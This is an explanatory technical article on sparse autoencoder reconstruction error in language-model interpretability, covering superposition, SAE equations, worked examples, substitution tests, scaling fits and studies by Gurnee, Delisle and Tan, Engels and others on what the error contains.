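# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as the unresolved part of a feature-level description

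## What does a sparse autoencoder describe, and what does it leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector that the language model computes at one point in its processing and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. One might be used when the text is in French, another when it mentions a dog. The sum almost never exactly equals the original vector, and the difference is the SAE error, the part of the model's internal state that the list of directions doesn't describe.

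### Activations, layers and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main activation is a running sum called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It starts as a vector that represents the token, and each layer takes a linear projection of the sum as input and adds its output to the sum.

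Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has parallel units called heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream into another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

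Individual neurons are an inconvenient vocabulary for describing a large language model because few of them seem to respond to a single thing. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Neurons certainly have to share limited space in the residual stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, Elhage and Nanda count 100 contributing neurons for every dimension.

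Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, any measurement along an overlapping direction picks up some of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

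*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why rarity helps with a worked example. Take two on-off concepts, each present with probability p, and store both in a single number h, the first minus the second. A positive h means that the first concept is present, and a negative h means that the second is. This rule fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p², or almost never for rare concepts. A purely linear estimate from h, however, never accounts for more than half the variance of either concept, no matter how rare they are. Recovering concepts from superposition therefore takes sparsity and a nonlinear step, and an SAE relies on both.

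How far this applies to full-sized models is less certain. Elhage, Hume and their colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

### The equations

An SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

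z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Sae(x) = Dz + b

x = Sae(x) + e

Here x is the activation and z is the hidden vector, which is much longer than x. W is the encoder's matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is the strength with which that direction enters the sum. An entry of z together with its column of D is a feature. (Many papers also call the network's own stored concepts "features". Whether the SAE's units match those concepts is an open question, and some researchers call the SAE's units "latents" to keep the two apart.)

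The third equation defines the SAE error e as the activation minus the reconstruction, so adding e to the reconstruction gives the exact activation, whether the SAE is good or bad.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets, over a large sample of activations, to minimise

‖x − Sae(x)‖² + S(z)

The first term is the squared length of e. The second, S(z), penalizes the use of features. Without some penalty of this kind, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct every activation exactly by copying its coordinates, which would explain nothing. The penalty leads to a larger error but a sum with fewer features. Part of the error therefore results from the penalty the researcher chose.

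In the original recipe, S(z) is a constant λ times the sum of the strengths, the L1 penalty. Two later variants are common:

- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output, sets the others to zero, and has no penalty term.
- A JumpReLU SAE passes an entry through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, sets it to zero otherwise, and pays λ for each active feature whatever its strength.

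Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean of ‖e‖² divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no improvement on always predicting the average activation. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B model with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and with L0 at 80 or 160. They fitted separate SAEs to the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs of every layer. Anthropic trained much larger SAEs, with up to 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Shi and colleagues, these explained at least 65% of the variance, which puts their FVU at 0.35 or below.

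A low FVU is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. When some directions occurred far more often than others, two standard SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions closely matched a learned one, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent.

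### One reconstruction in numbers

Suppose an activation has three entries and the SAE has four features, with the directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same four directions, so its raw output for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. For x = (3, 4, 1), the raw outputs are 3, 4, 1 and 5. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest, 5, and returns z = (0, 0, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 5 × d₄ = (3, 4, 0), and the error is e = (0, 0, 1). The error has squared length 1 and the activation has squared length 26, so a single feature captures about 96% of the activation's squared length.

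The error in this case comes from the budget, because the SAE has a feature for the third entry but the limit of one active feature excluded it. If we delete d₃ from the dictionary, the error is still (0, 0, 1), but a larger budget no longer removes it, because the SAE has no feature for that direction. One error vector can have several causes, and we can't tell them apart from the vector alone.

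Features that the SAE has not learned are the most obvious source of error in practice. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, as in the Korznikov test. Some features also never activate after training, and these "dead" features contribute nothing to reconstruction. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of features were dead in wide SAEs trained without countermeasures, compared with 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE trained with them.

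Shrinkage is a side effect of the L1 penalty. If feature 4 is the only active feature and λ = 1, the total loss at strength s is (5 − s)² + 1 + s, which is lowest at s = 4.5 rather than at the correct value of 5. The SAE finds the right direction but underestimates the strength, so the error grows to (0.3, 0.4, 1). TopK and JumpReLU avoid this particular problem because neither penalizes strength.

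The encoder can also choose the wrong features. With k = 2 in the example, the two largest raw outputs are 5 and 4, so the SAE activates features 4 and 2 and returns (3, 8, 0). The squared error rises from 1 to 17, although features 4 and 3 at strengths 5 and 1 would have rebuilt x exactly. The error rises because d₂ and d₄ overlap and the encoder counts the same content twice. Training would adjust W to avoid an error this obvious, but an encoder that makes a single near-linear pass cannot search through combinations of features as an exact solver would. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss the amortization gap and notes that it can be nonzero even when a better sparse code exists. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Gregor and LeCun that learning a good map from inputs to codes took a specialised recurrent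 network, even with a fixed, known dictionary and the correct codes supplied as training examples.

Some SAE designers nevertheless argue for keeping the encoder simple. They reason that a language model has only linear maps and simple nonlinearities to work with, so it may be unable to use a concept that takes an elaborate search to recover. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this argument when its proponents made it.

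The last source of error is structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. An activation might contain a dense component, made of small amounts of many features on every token, which an SAE could not represent without incurring too large a sparsity penalty. Or a concept might lie along a curve. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside several language models, and an SAE can only cover a circle with several separate directions. Such curvature makes a good approximation harder, but it does not prove that some error must always remain. Engels and colleagues proposed the dense component after separating the part of e that a linear map of x predicts from the rest, but its presence in trained models is still a hypothesis.

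### Missing state and missing computation

An SAE describes an activation but doesn't explain how the model computes the next one from it, because the MLP layer in between remains opaque. To address this gap, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses a transcoder, which it defines as a wider, sparsely active replacement for an MLP layer. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and is trained to match the MLP's output. When transcoders replace the MLPs, one feature's direct contribution to a later one is the first feature's strength times a fixed number that depends only on the transcoders' weights.

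Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(j) is the vector of feature strengths at layer j, the estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

with a separate decoder matrix for each pair of layers. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true output y(ℓ), summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

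The transcoder error y − ŷ resembles the SAE error. On the residual stream, both are vectors of the same dimension, and adding either one back restores the original model's values. But the SAE error is the part of an activation that no feature accounts for, whereas the transcoder error reflects what the features miss about how the MLP layer computes its output from its input.

Either error can be zero while the other is large. SAEs with e = 0 at every layer would describe each activation completely, but they still wouldn't give a simple rule for getting from one layer's features to the next layer's. A perfect transcoder would reproduce everything the MLP adds, but its input is the whole activation, which may include content that no feature represents. In the replacement model, transcoders replace all the MLP layers, so an error at one layer changes the input to the next. Ameisen and colleagues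 observe that these errors can compound, and they correct for this by adding the errors back as separate "error nodes".

### Do the features at one layer determine the features at the next?

Physicists face a similar question whenever they describe a system by only some of its variables, as when they simulate a fluid on a grid too coarse to show small eddies. The variables they keep are called resolved, and the ones they drop are called unresolved. A description is closed if the resolved variables alone determine their next values. The closure term is the effect of the unresolved variables on those next values.

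For an SAE, the resolved variables are the feature strengths z, the unresolved variables are the entries of e, and "next" means the next layer. Attention brings in other tokens, so strictly z and e have to cover every token position up to the current one. The model computes the next activation from the full sum Dz + b + e. The closure term is the difference between the next layer's features with e and without it.

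The numerical example shows how a description can fail to be closed. With k = 1, the activations (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1) both give z = (0, 0, 0, 5). Suppose the next MLP layer has a neuron that outputs the activation's third entry when it is positive and zero otherwise, and a feature at the next layer depends on that neuron. The feature is active for the first activation and inactive for the second. Since z is the same for both, it cannot determine whether the feature is active, even though the error is only 4% of the activation's squared length.

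The same error would be harmless if later layers did not depend on the third entry, because the closure term would then be zero. It would also be harmless if the third entry equalled 1 whenever feature 4 had strength 5. The error e would then still affect the next layer, but z would determine e, so the description would be closed. The size of e alone therefore does not determine whether the description is closed. That depends on how strongly later layers respond to e and how much of e the features already determine, both of which must be measured for a trained language model.

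## How much does a model lose when the error is removed?

Subtracting the SAE error e from an activation x leaves the reconstruction Sae(x). Researchers can make this substitution while a language model runs, so that later layers receive only what the features describe, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This is the usual test of how strongly later layers respond to the error.

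### The substitution test

The researcher runs the model normally up to the layer that the SAE describes and replaces each token's activation there with the SAE's reconstruction. The researcher then runs the remaining layers and compares the predictions with those of the unmodified model.

One way to compare the model with and without the error is by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token. The rise in this loss when the error is removed measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

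The other common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes in the probabilities of all tokens. If P is the original distribution over the next token and Q is the distribution after the substitution, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. It is zero only if P and Q are identical.

Loss and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, preferred KL divergence for this reason. A reader of that post replied that some of these shifts among wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation, in which case the loss would be the better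 guide. The loss can also fall after a substitution if the change happens to favour the right token, whereas the KL divergence is never negative.

### How the error shrinks as SAEs grow

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and a series of OpenAI models ending with GPT-4. They trained the largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network.

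They first asked how the size of the error depends on the number of features n and the number of active features k. For SAEs trained until they stopped improving, they fitted the formula

FVU(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

The FVU here is measured on activations that were first centred and rescaled to the same length. The first term shrinks as the SAE gains features, but the second doesn't contain n, so adding features cannot bring the FVU below it.

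At k = 128, the formula puts the floor at 0.18. With 100,000 features the first term adds another 0.17, for a total FVU of about 0.35. Extrapolating to 16 million features cuts the first term to about 0.05 and leaves the floor where it was, so most of the remaining error would then come from the constant. A larger k lowers the floor only slowly, from 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.16 at k = 512. (The formula breaks down when k approaches the number of dimensions, since reconstruction then becomes trivial.)

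Gao and colleagues were unsure whether a constant term should exist, but including one made the fits substantially better. They suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. We can't tell from the fit whether that's right. The fit describes TopK SAEs with a simple encoder over a limited range of sizes, and a different design might have a different constant term.

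In the substitution test, replacing GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* lists this among the method's limitations, and adds that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. If the constant term is real, even that many features would leave some error unless k also grew.

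### Why "loss recovered" looks so good

A reader could easily come away from the SAE literature with a rosier picture, because many papers report a score called loss recovered:

recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L)/(L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss when the activations are set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so the score compares the SAE with a model that has lost all of that computation.

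Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 12 when the activations are set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the loss raises it by 1.8% of that 10-nat difference, to 2.18. A capable model may have needed a great deal of extra training to get from 2.18 to 2, even though the difference is small next to 12. The GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues report the score in a footnote and argue that equivalent pretraining compute is the more natural unit.

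*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports losses that allow a similar comparison between whole models. On the paper's test text, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.97 nats, and Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth of the parameters, has a loss of 3.19. Putting an SAE into the middle layer of the larger model raises its loss to 3.20, which cancels its whole advantage over the smaller one. Yet the SAE recovers 97% of the loss when the baseline is a model that guesses evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A reader could not tell from that score that anything was wrong. This SAE had only 16,384 features and five million training activations, so a better one would presumably raise the loss less.

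Compute equivalents can only be calculated with a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model in question, and they reduce the damage to a single average. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at particular tasks instead. They took SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small, all trained on passages of 128 tokens, and replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions one layer at a time.

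On 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, unmodified GPT-2 small scored 26.6%. Replacing activations with their reconstructions reduced accuracy only a little in early layers and appreciably more in late layers. On 1,000 questions from the Children's Book Test, where passages are much longer than the autoencoders' training length of 128 tokens, the unmodified model scored 41.9%. Replacement in early layers reduced accuracy to about zero, and replacement in late layers reduced it by about a third. Beyond the training length, the reconstructions got much worse and the features stopped being sparse, a failure that would not have shown up in the average loss on short passages.

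### One direction can hide most of the error

The FVU also has a baseline problem. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in the text, have activations with some entries far larger than the rest. These massive activations are mostly the same whatever the text is about, and they attract attention from later tokens. Because variance is an average of squares, a handful of such tokens can account for nearly all of the variance in the activations.

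Delisle and Tan measured the consequences with TopK SAEs on the middle layers of several open models. They used k = 64 and four times as many features as dimensions. In each model they found the first principal component, which is the single direction along which activations vary most, and split the FVU in two:

FVU = w · FVU_main + (1 − w) · FVU_content

Here w is the share of the variance along the main direction, FVU_main is the unexplained fraction of that variance, and FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of the rest. The SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost exactly, so FVU_main is close to zero and the total FVU is roughly (1 − w) times FVU_content.

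In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989. The SAEs leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, but content variance is only about 0.11% of the total, so the total FVU is about 0.0004. Variance explained, as usually reported, would be 99.96%.

The table gives their results for nine models. The loss increase is the rise in cross-entropy, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The "bypass" columns refer to a remedy described below.

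| Model | Variance along main direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, bypass | Loss increase | Loss increase, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
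| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Judged by total FVU, Qwen-2.5-7B has the best SAE in the table and Gemma-2-9B the worst. Judged by content FVU, Qwen's is the worst.

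The main direction also uses up the SAE's limited number of active features. One feature pointing along it would be enough, but TopK training doesn't penalize using several. Two features can each point partly along the main direction and partly sideways, with opposite sideways parts that cancel. Separate training runs learn different sets of such features. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with the main direction, which left almost none for the rest of the activation.

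This also distorts the ranking of features by importance. Deleting one feature from a cancelling set leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled, which does a lot of damage and makes the deleted feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

The remedy, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, is to subtract each activation's component along the main direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. In effect, this adds one resolved variable to the description that is active on every token and that the SAE doesn't have to learn. In the five models where important features had been least reproducible, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 that recur across runs from 4–13% to 73–99.5%.

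The bypass's effect on the error varies widely by model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it cut content FVU by 33.9% and the loss increase by 43.8%. Nearly all of the improvement in content FVU remained when k was reduced to 63 to compensate for the extra number. In the other eight models, content FVU fell by 0.8% to 4.9%, and the loss increase by 0.6% to 10.6%. So massive activations explain why some reported FVUs are implausibly small, but they explain little of the error outside Qwen-2.5-7B. Even with the bypass, 11% to 28% of the content variance remains unexplained.

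Whether a published FVU has this problem depends on how the activations were prepared. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is 10.9 times total FVU on the raw activations but only 1.03 times on the rescaled activations it was designed for. The scaling results of Gao and colleagues should therefore be largely unaffected. In Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs for Qwen models, the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 98.8 on all tokens. Excluding the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowers it to about 1.03 in the layers that Delisle and Tan tested. Discarding the first token isn't always enough. It reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

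### Does the error do more harm than its length implies?

Even the corrected FVU is not a good guide to how much the loss rises when the error is removed. In the table, Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU, yet its loss rises about twice as much as that of Llama-3.1-8B, whose content FVU is more than twice as high. These models differ in depth and loss, but there are discrepancies within a single model too. Gao and colleagues found that, for SAEs of one type with the same L0, the rise in loss follows a clean power law in the size of the error. The relation differs between types. For an error of the same size, the loss rises less with a TopK SAE than with other types, so the direction of e evidently matters as well as its length.

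Gurnee tested whether the effect of SAE error depends only on its length, using GPT-2 small, SAEs with 32 times as many features as dimensions, and 2 million tokens of text in sequences of 128. For each activation x, Gurnee drew a random point at the same distance from x as the SAE's reconstruction, substituted it for x, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. If only length mattered, the random point and the reconstruction would produce the same KL divergence on average.

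At every layer of the residual stream, replacing the activation with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as replacing it with the random point. The rise in loss was also 2 to 4 times as large. The entire distribution of KL values shifted upward, so a few tokens with very large KL values could not explain the difference. Shrinkage could not explain it either.

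The gap might have arisen because SAE errors on neighbouring tokens are similar and add up, whereas independent random vectors tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, the 32nd, in each of 16,000 contexts and tracked the predictions at the following 16 positions. All the KL values were smaller, but the reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL of the random point, both at that token and at the next one, with one exception in the final layer. The gap can therefore arise without errors accumulating across tokens.

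The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected this because an attention layer contributes only one of the many terms in the residual stream.

The results also varied a lot from token to token. For each of several tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the effect of the reconstruction with the effects of 500 random vectors. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, but the gap was no larger on average for rare tokens than for common ones.

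Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing them further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model. Gurnee also acknowledged that the comparison has a weakness, because activations do not spread evenly over the space they lie in.

### Choosing a fairer random vector

As an invented example, suppose that GPT-2's activations vary in only 200 of their 768 dimensions, and that later layers respond equally to those 200 and ignore the rest. A random vector would have on average 200/768, or 26%, of its squared length in those 200 dimensions. An SAE error lies mostly where activations vary, so nearly all of its squared length would be in them. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the SAE error would increase it about 3.8 times as much as a random vector of the same length. That is within Gurnee's range, even though the SAE in this example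 has no flaw other than having some error.

The general version uses a standard approximation. If δ is a small change to an activation, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ P(t) g(t) g(t)ᵀ

where g(t) is the gradient of log P(t) with respect to the activation, meaning the direction in which a small step raises that token's probability fastest. For random vectors of length ε that favour no direction, the average is ½ε² times the mean of F's diagonal entries, so every dimension counts equally. For random vectors shaped like real activations, the average gives more weight to dimensions in which activations vary more. If the model responds most strongly in those dimensions, the second average will be larger.

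In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) generated random activations with the same mean and covariance (how much each pair of entries varies together) as real ones. Moving a GPT-2 activation towards one of these changed the output far more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. They concluded that uniformly random directions are a poor baseline.

They also observed that real activations sit on plateaus. When they rotated an activation towards random targets, the model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. They tentatively suggested that a network using superposition must suppress small interference to keep it from building up. A vector in a uniformly random direction spreads its length thinly over thousands of features, so most of its effect would fall below the suppression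 threshold. An SAE error might be concentrated in a few features and so exceed the threshold.

If so, Gurnee's gap would be mildly good news for SAEs, because it would mean that their errors lie along directions the model uses. A reader of the original post had already suggested this. But the explanation predicts that the reconstruction should reliably do more damage than random vectors, and for some tokens in Gurnee's 500-vector test it did not.

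The new baseline also had a flaw. It moved an activation x towards a random target r, and that direction, r − x, contains −x, so part of the damage came from erasing the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by moving x along the difference between two other activations, r₁ − r₂. They built one version from real activations and another from random ones with matching covariance.

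They repeated Gurnee's experiment with these directions. They found the same gap as before when comparing against evenly random vectors, but it mostly disappeared with the new baselines, whose KL divergences were generally close to those of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the covariance-based version matched the reconstructions almost exactly for SAEs with a range of L0 values. They therefore write in the abstract that the errors are no longer pathologically large. They are more cautious in the body of the paper because the match varied considerably from layer to layer and they could not explain why.

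Gurnee compared the SAE error with an average direction in the whole space and found that the error does more damage. Lee and Heimersheim compared it with ordinary differences between activations, and in most of their comparisons the error did no more damage than those differences. Their results were almost the same whether they built the baseline from real activations or from matched random ones. This suggests that the covariance accounts for most of the original gap, and that features or suppression thresholds are hardly needed to explain it.

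But this does not make the error harmless. If e does about as much damage as an equally long difference between two real activations, later layers must respond to it roughly as they respond to ordinary changes in the model's state, so it is not just noise with no effect on them. Lee and Heimersheim's result removes the evidence that SAEs make especially harmful errors, but it does not change the measured increases in loss.

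Reconstructions may also differ from real activations in a way that neither baseline detects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features were more like real ones when they copied some of the statistical and geometric properties of real feature combinations. But they still lacked the plateaus around real activations, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. If reconstructions lack these plateaus too, a second disturbance, such as an SAE error at a later layer, might do more harm to a reconstruction than to the original activation.

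### The error and the prediction gradient

In an apparent exception, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *ScopeSAE* that removing the error improved next-token predictions. They had trained an SAE whose error is nearly perpendicular to the direction that matters most for those predictions.

The method chooses a layer separately for each token. For every candidate layer, it multiplies the activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which estimates how much that log-probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. It then picks the layer with the highest score relative to the others and trains a single TopK SAE on all the chosen activations. The language model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with layers 3 to 11 as candidates.

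They then measured the absolute cosine between the SAE error and the gradient, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the average for random vectors is √(2/(2048π)), or 0.0176. The average for the error was 0.0103, so it was less aligned with the gradient than a random vector would be. The original activations averaged 0.0329 and the reconstructions 0.0420.

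With k = 64, substituting the reconstruction lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20 nats. The reconstruction from an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10 nats. To find the source of the improvement, Zeng and colleagues split the error into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction separately. Adding the parallel part lowered the loss by a further 0.11 nats, so the SAE had discarded some useful information. Adding the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33 nats. They concluded that the SAE improves predictions by discarding information that is irrelevant to the predictions.

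The part of the error perpendicular to the gradient had three times as much effect on the loss as the parallel part. The gradient, which predicts the effect of very small changes, predicts no effect from the perpendicular part. The error is evidently too large for the gradient to predict what removing it will do. A small cosine with the gradient therefore doesn't show that later layers ignore the error, and "irrelevant" is too strong a description of what the experiment found.

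The result also doesn't contradict Gurnee's. The cosine involves the gradient for only the token that came next, whereas the KL divergence depends, through the matrix F, on the gradients for all candidate tokens. An error can therefore be perpendicular to the next token's gradient and still shift probability among the other tokens. That appears to have happened here. On the KL measure that Zeng and colleagues report, their SAE scores 495 and the ordinary TopK SAE 109, so the SAE that lowered the loss changed the model's predictions much more. They didn't compare its error with random vectors of the same length, which would have tested Gurnee's claim directly.

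The improvement also seems to depend on this departure from the original model. When they retrained the decoder to match the original predictions, the KL score fell to 98 and the loss ended up 0.07 nats above that of the unmodified model. The loss fell by about the same amount when they chose layers using the model's own top prediction instead of the correct next token, so access to the correct token probably doesn't explain the improvement. A possible explanation is that the original model had room to improve, since its developers had tuned it to follow instructions and its loss on the web text used for testing was about 4 nats.

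An SAE that lowers the model's loss describes the model no better than one that raises it. A faithful description would reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, so an SAE that improves the predictions has changed the computation it was meant to describe.

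## What is in the error, and how much of it can be predicted?

Later layers respond to the SAE error, so a full explanation of the model has to account for what the error contains. Engels and colleagues, who call the error the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders, studied its contents indirectly by asking how much of it a linear function of the activation can predict.

If any function of x is allowed, all of the error can be predicted, because an SAE is a fixed function and anyone who has x can compute Sae(x) and subtract it from x. Restricting the prediction to linear functions is useful because different faults produce errors that depend on x in different ways. If an SAE lacks a feature for the third entry of every activation, the error is that third entry, and a linear map predicts it perfectly. Suppose instead that the SAE has learned a concept's direction exactly but activates the feature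 only when the concept's strength exceeds 0.5. If strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, the error equals the strength below the threshold and zero above it, and the best straight-line fit predicts only 20% of the variance in the error.

### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues used publicly released SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of them and measured R², the share of variance it predicts, on the other 97,000.

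Leaving out constant offsets, the regressions are

‖e‖² ≈ a·x

e ≈ Bx

‖e_large‖² ≈ c‖e_small‖²

Given the activation, the vector a predicts the squared length of the error, and the matrix B predicts the error vector itself. The scalar c predicts the squared length of a large SAE's error from the squared length of a smaller SAE's error on the same token.

Engels and colleagues found that the activation predicts the length of the error very well, with R² between 70% and 95% across models, layers, SAE widths and values of L0. The prediction is worse at the ends of each network. For SAEs with L0 near 50, R² is low in the first few layers, rises quickly to between 80% and 95%, and drops steeply in the last few. In Gemma 2 9B, token identity, the number of active features, the length of the activation and the model's loss were all much worse predictors than the full activation, except in the first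 few layers, where token identity did better.

The error vector is harder to predict. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for SAEs with more features or a higher L0. The cosine between Bx and x was about 0.5, so B does more than correct shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and if B only corrected for this, Bx would point the same way as x and the cosine would be near 1.

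The comparison covered all pairs of SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with L0 near 60. R² was high for every pair, but lower when the two SAEs differed more in size. A small SAE and a large one mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly, so widening an SAE shrinks its errors without much changing where they fall. A researcher can use a small SAE to estimate which text a larger one will reconstruct badly before training the larger one.

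### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression divides the error into two vectors. The linear error is the prediction Bx, and the nonlinear error n is whatever remains, so that

x = Sae(x) + Bx + n

Engels and colleagues define the nonlinear FVU as the fraction of the activations' variance that Sae(x) and Bx together leave unexplained. It is roughly the ordinary FVU multiplied by 1 − R², where R² comes from the error-vector regression.

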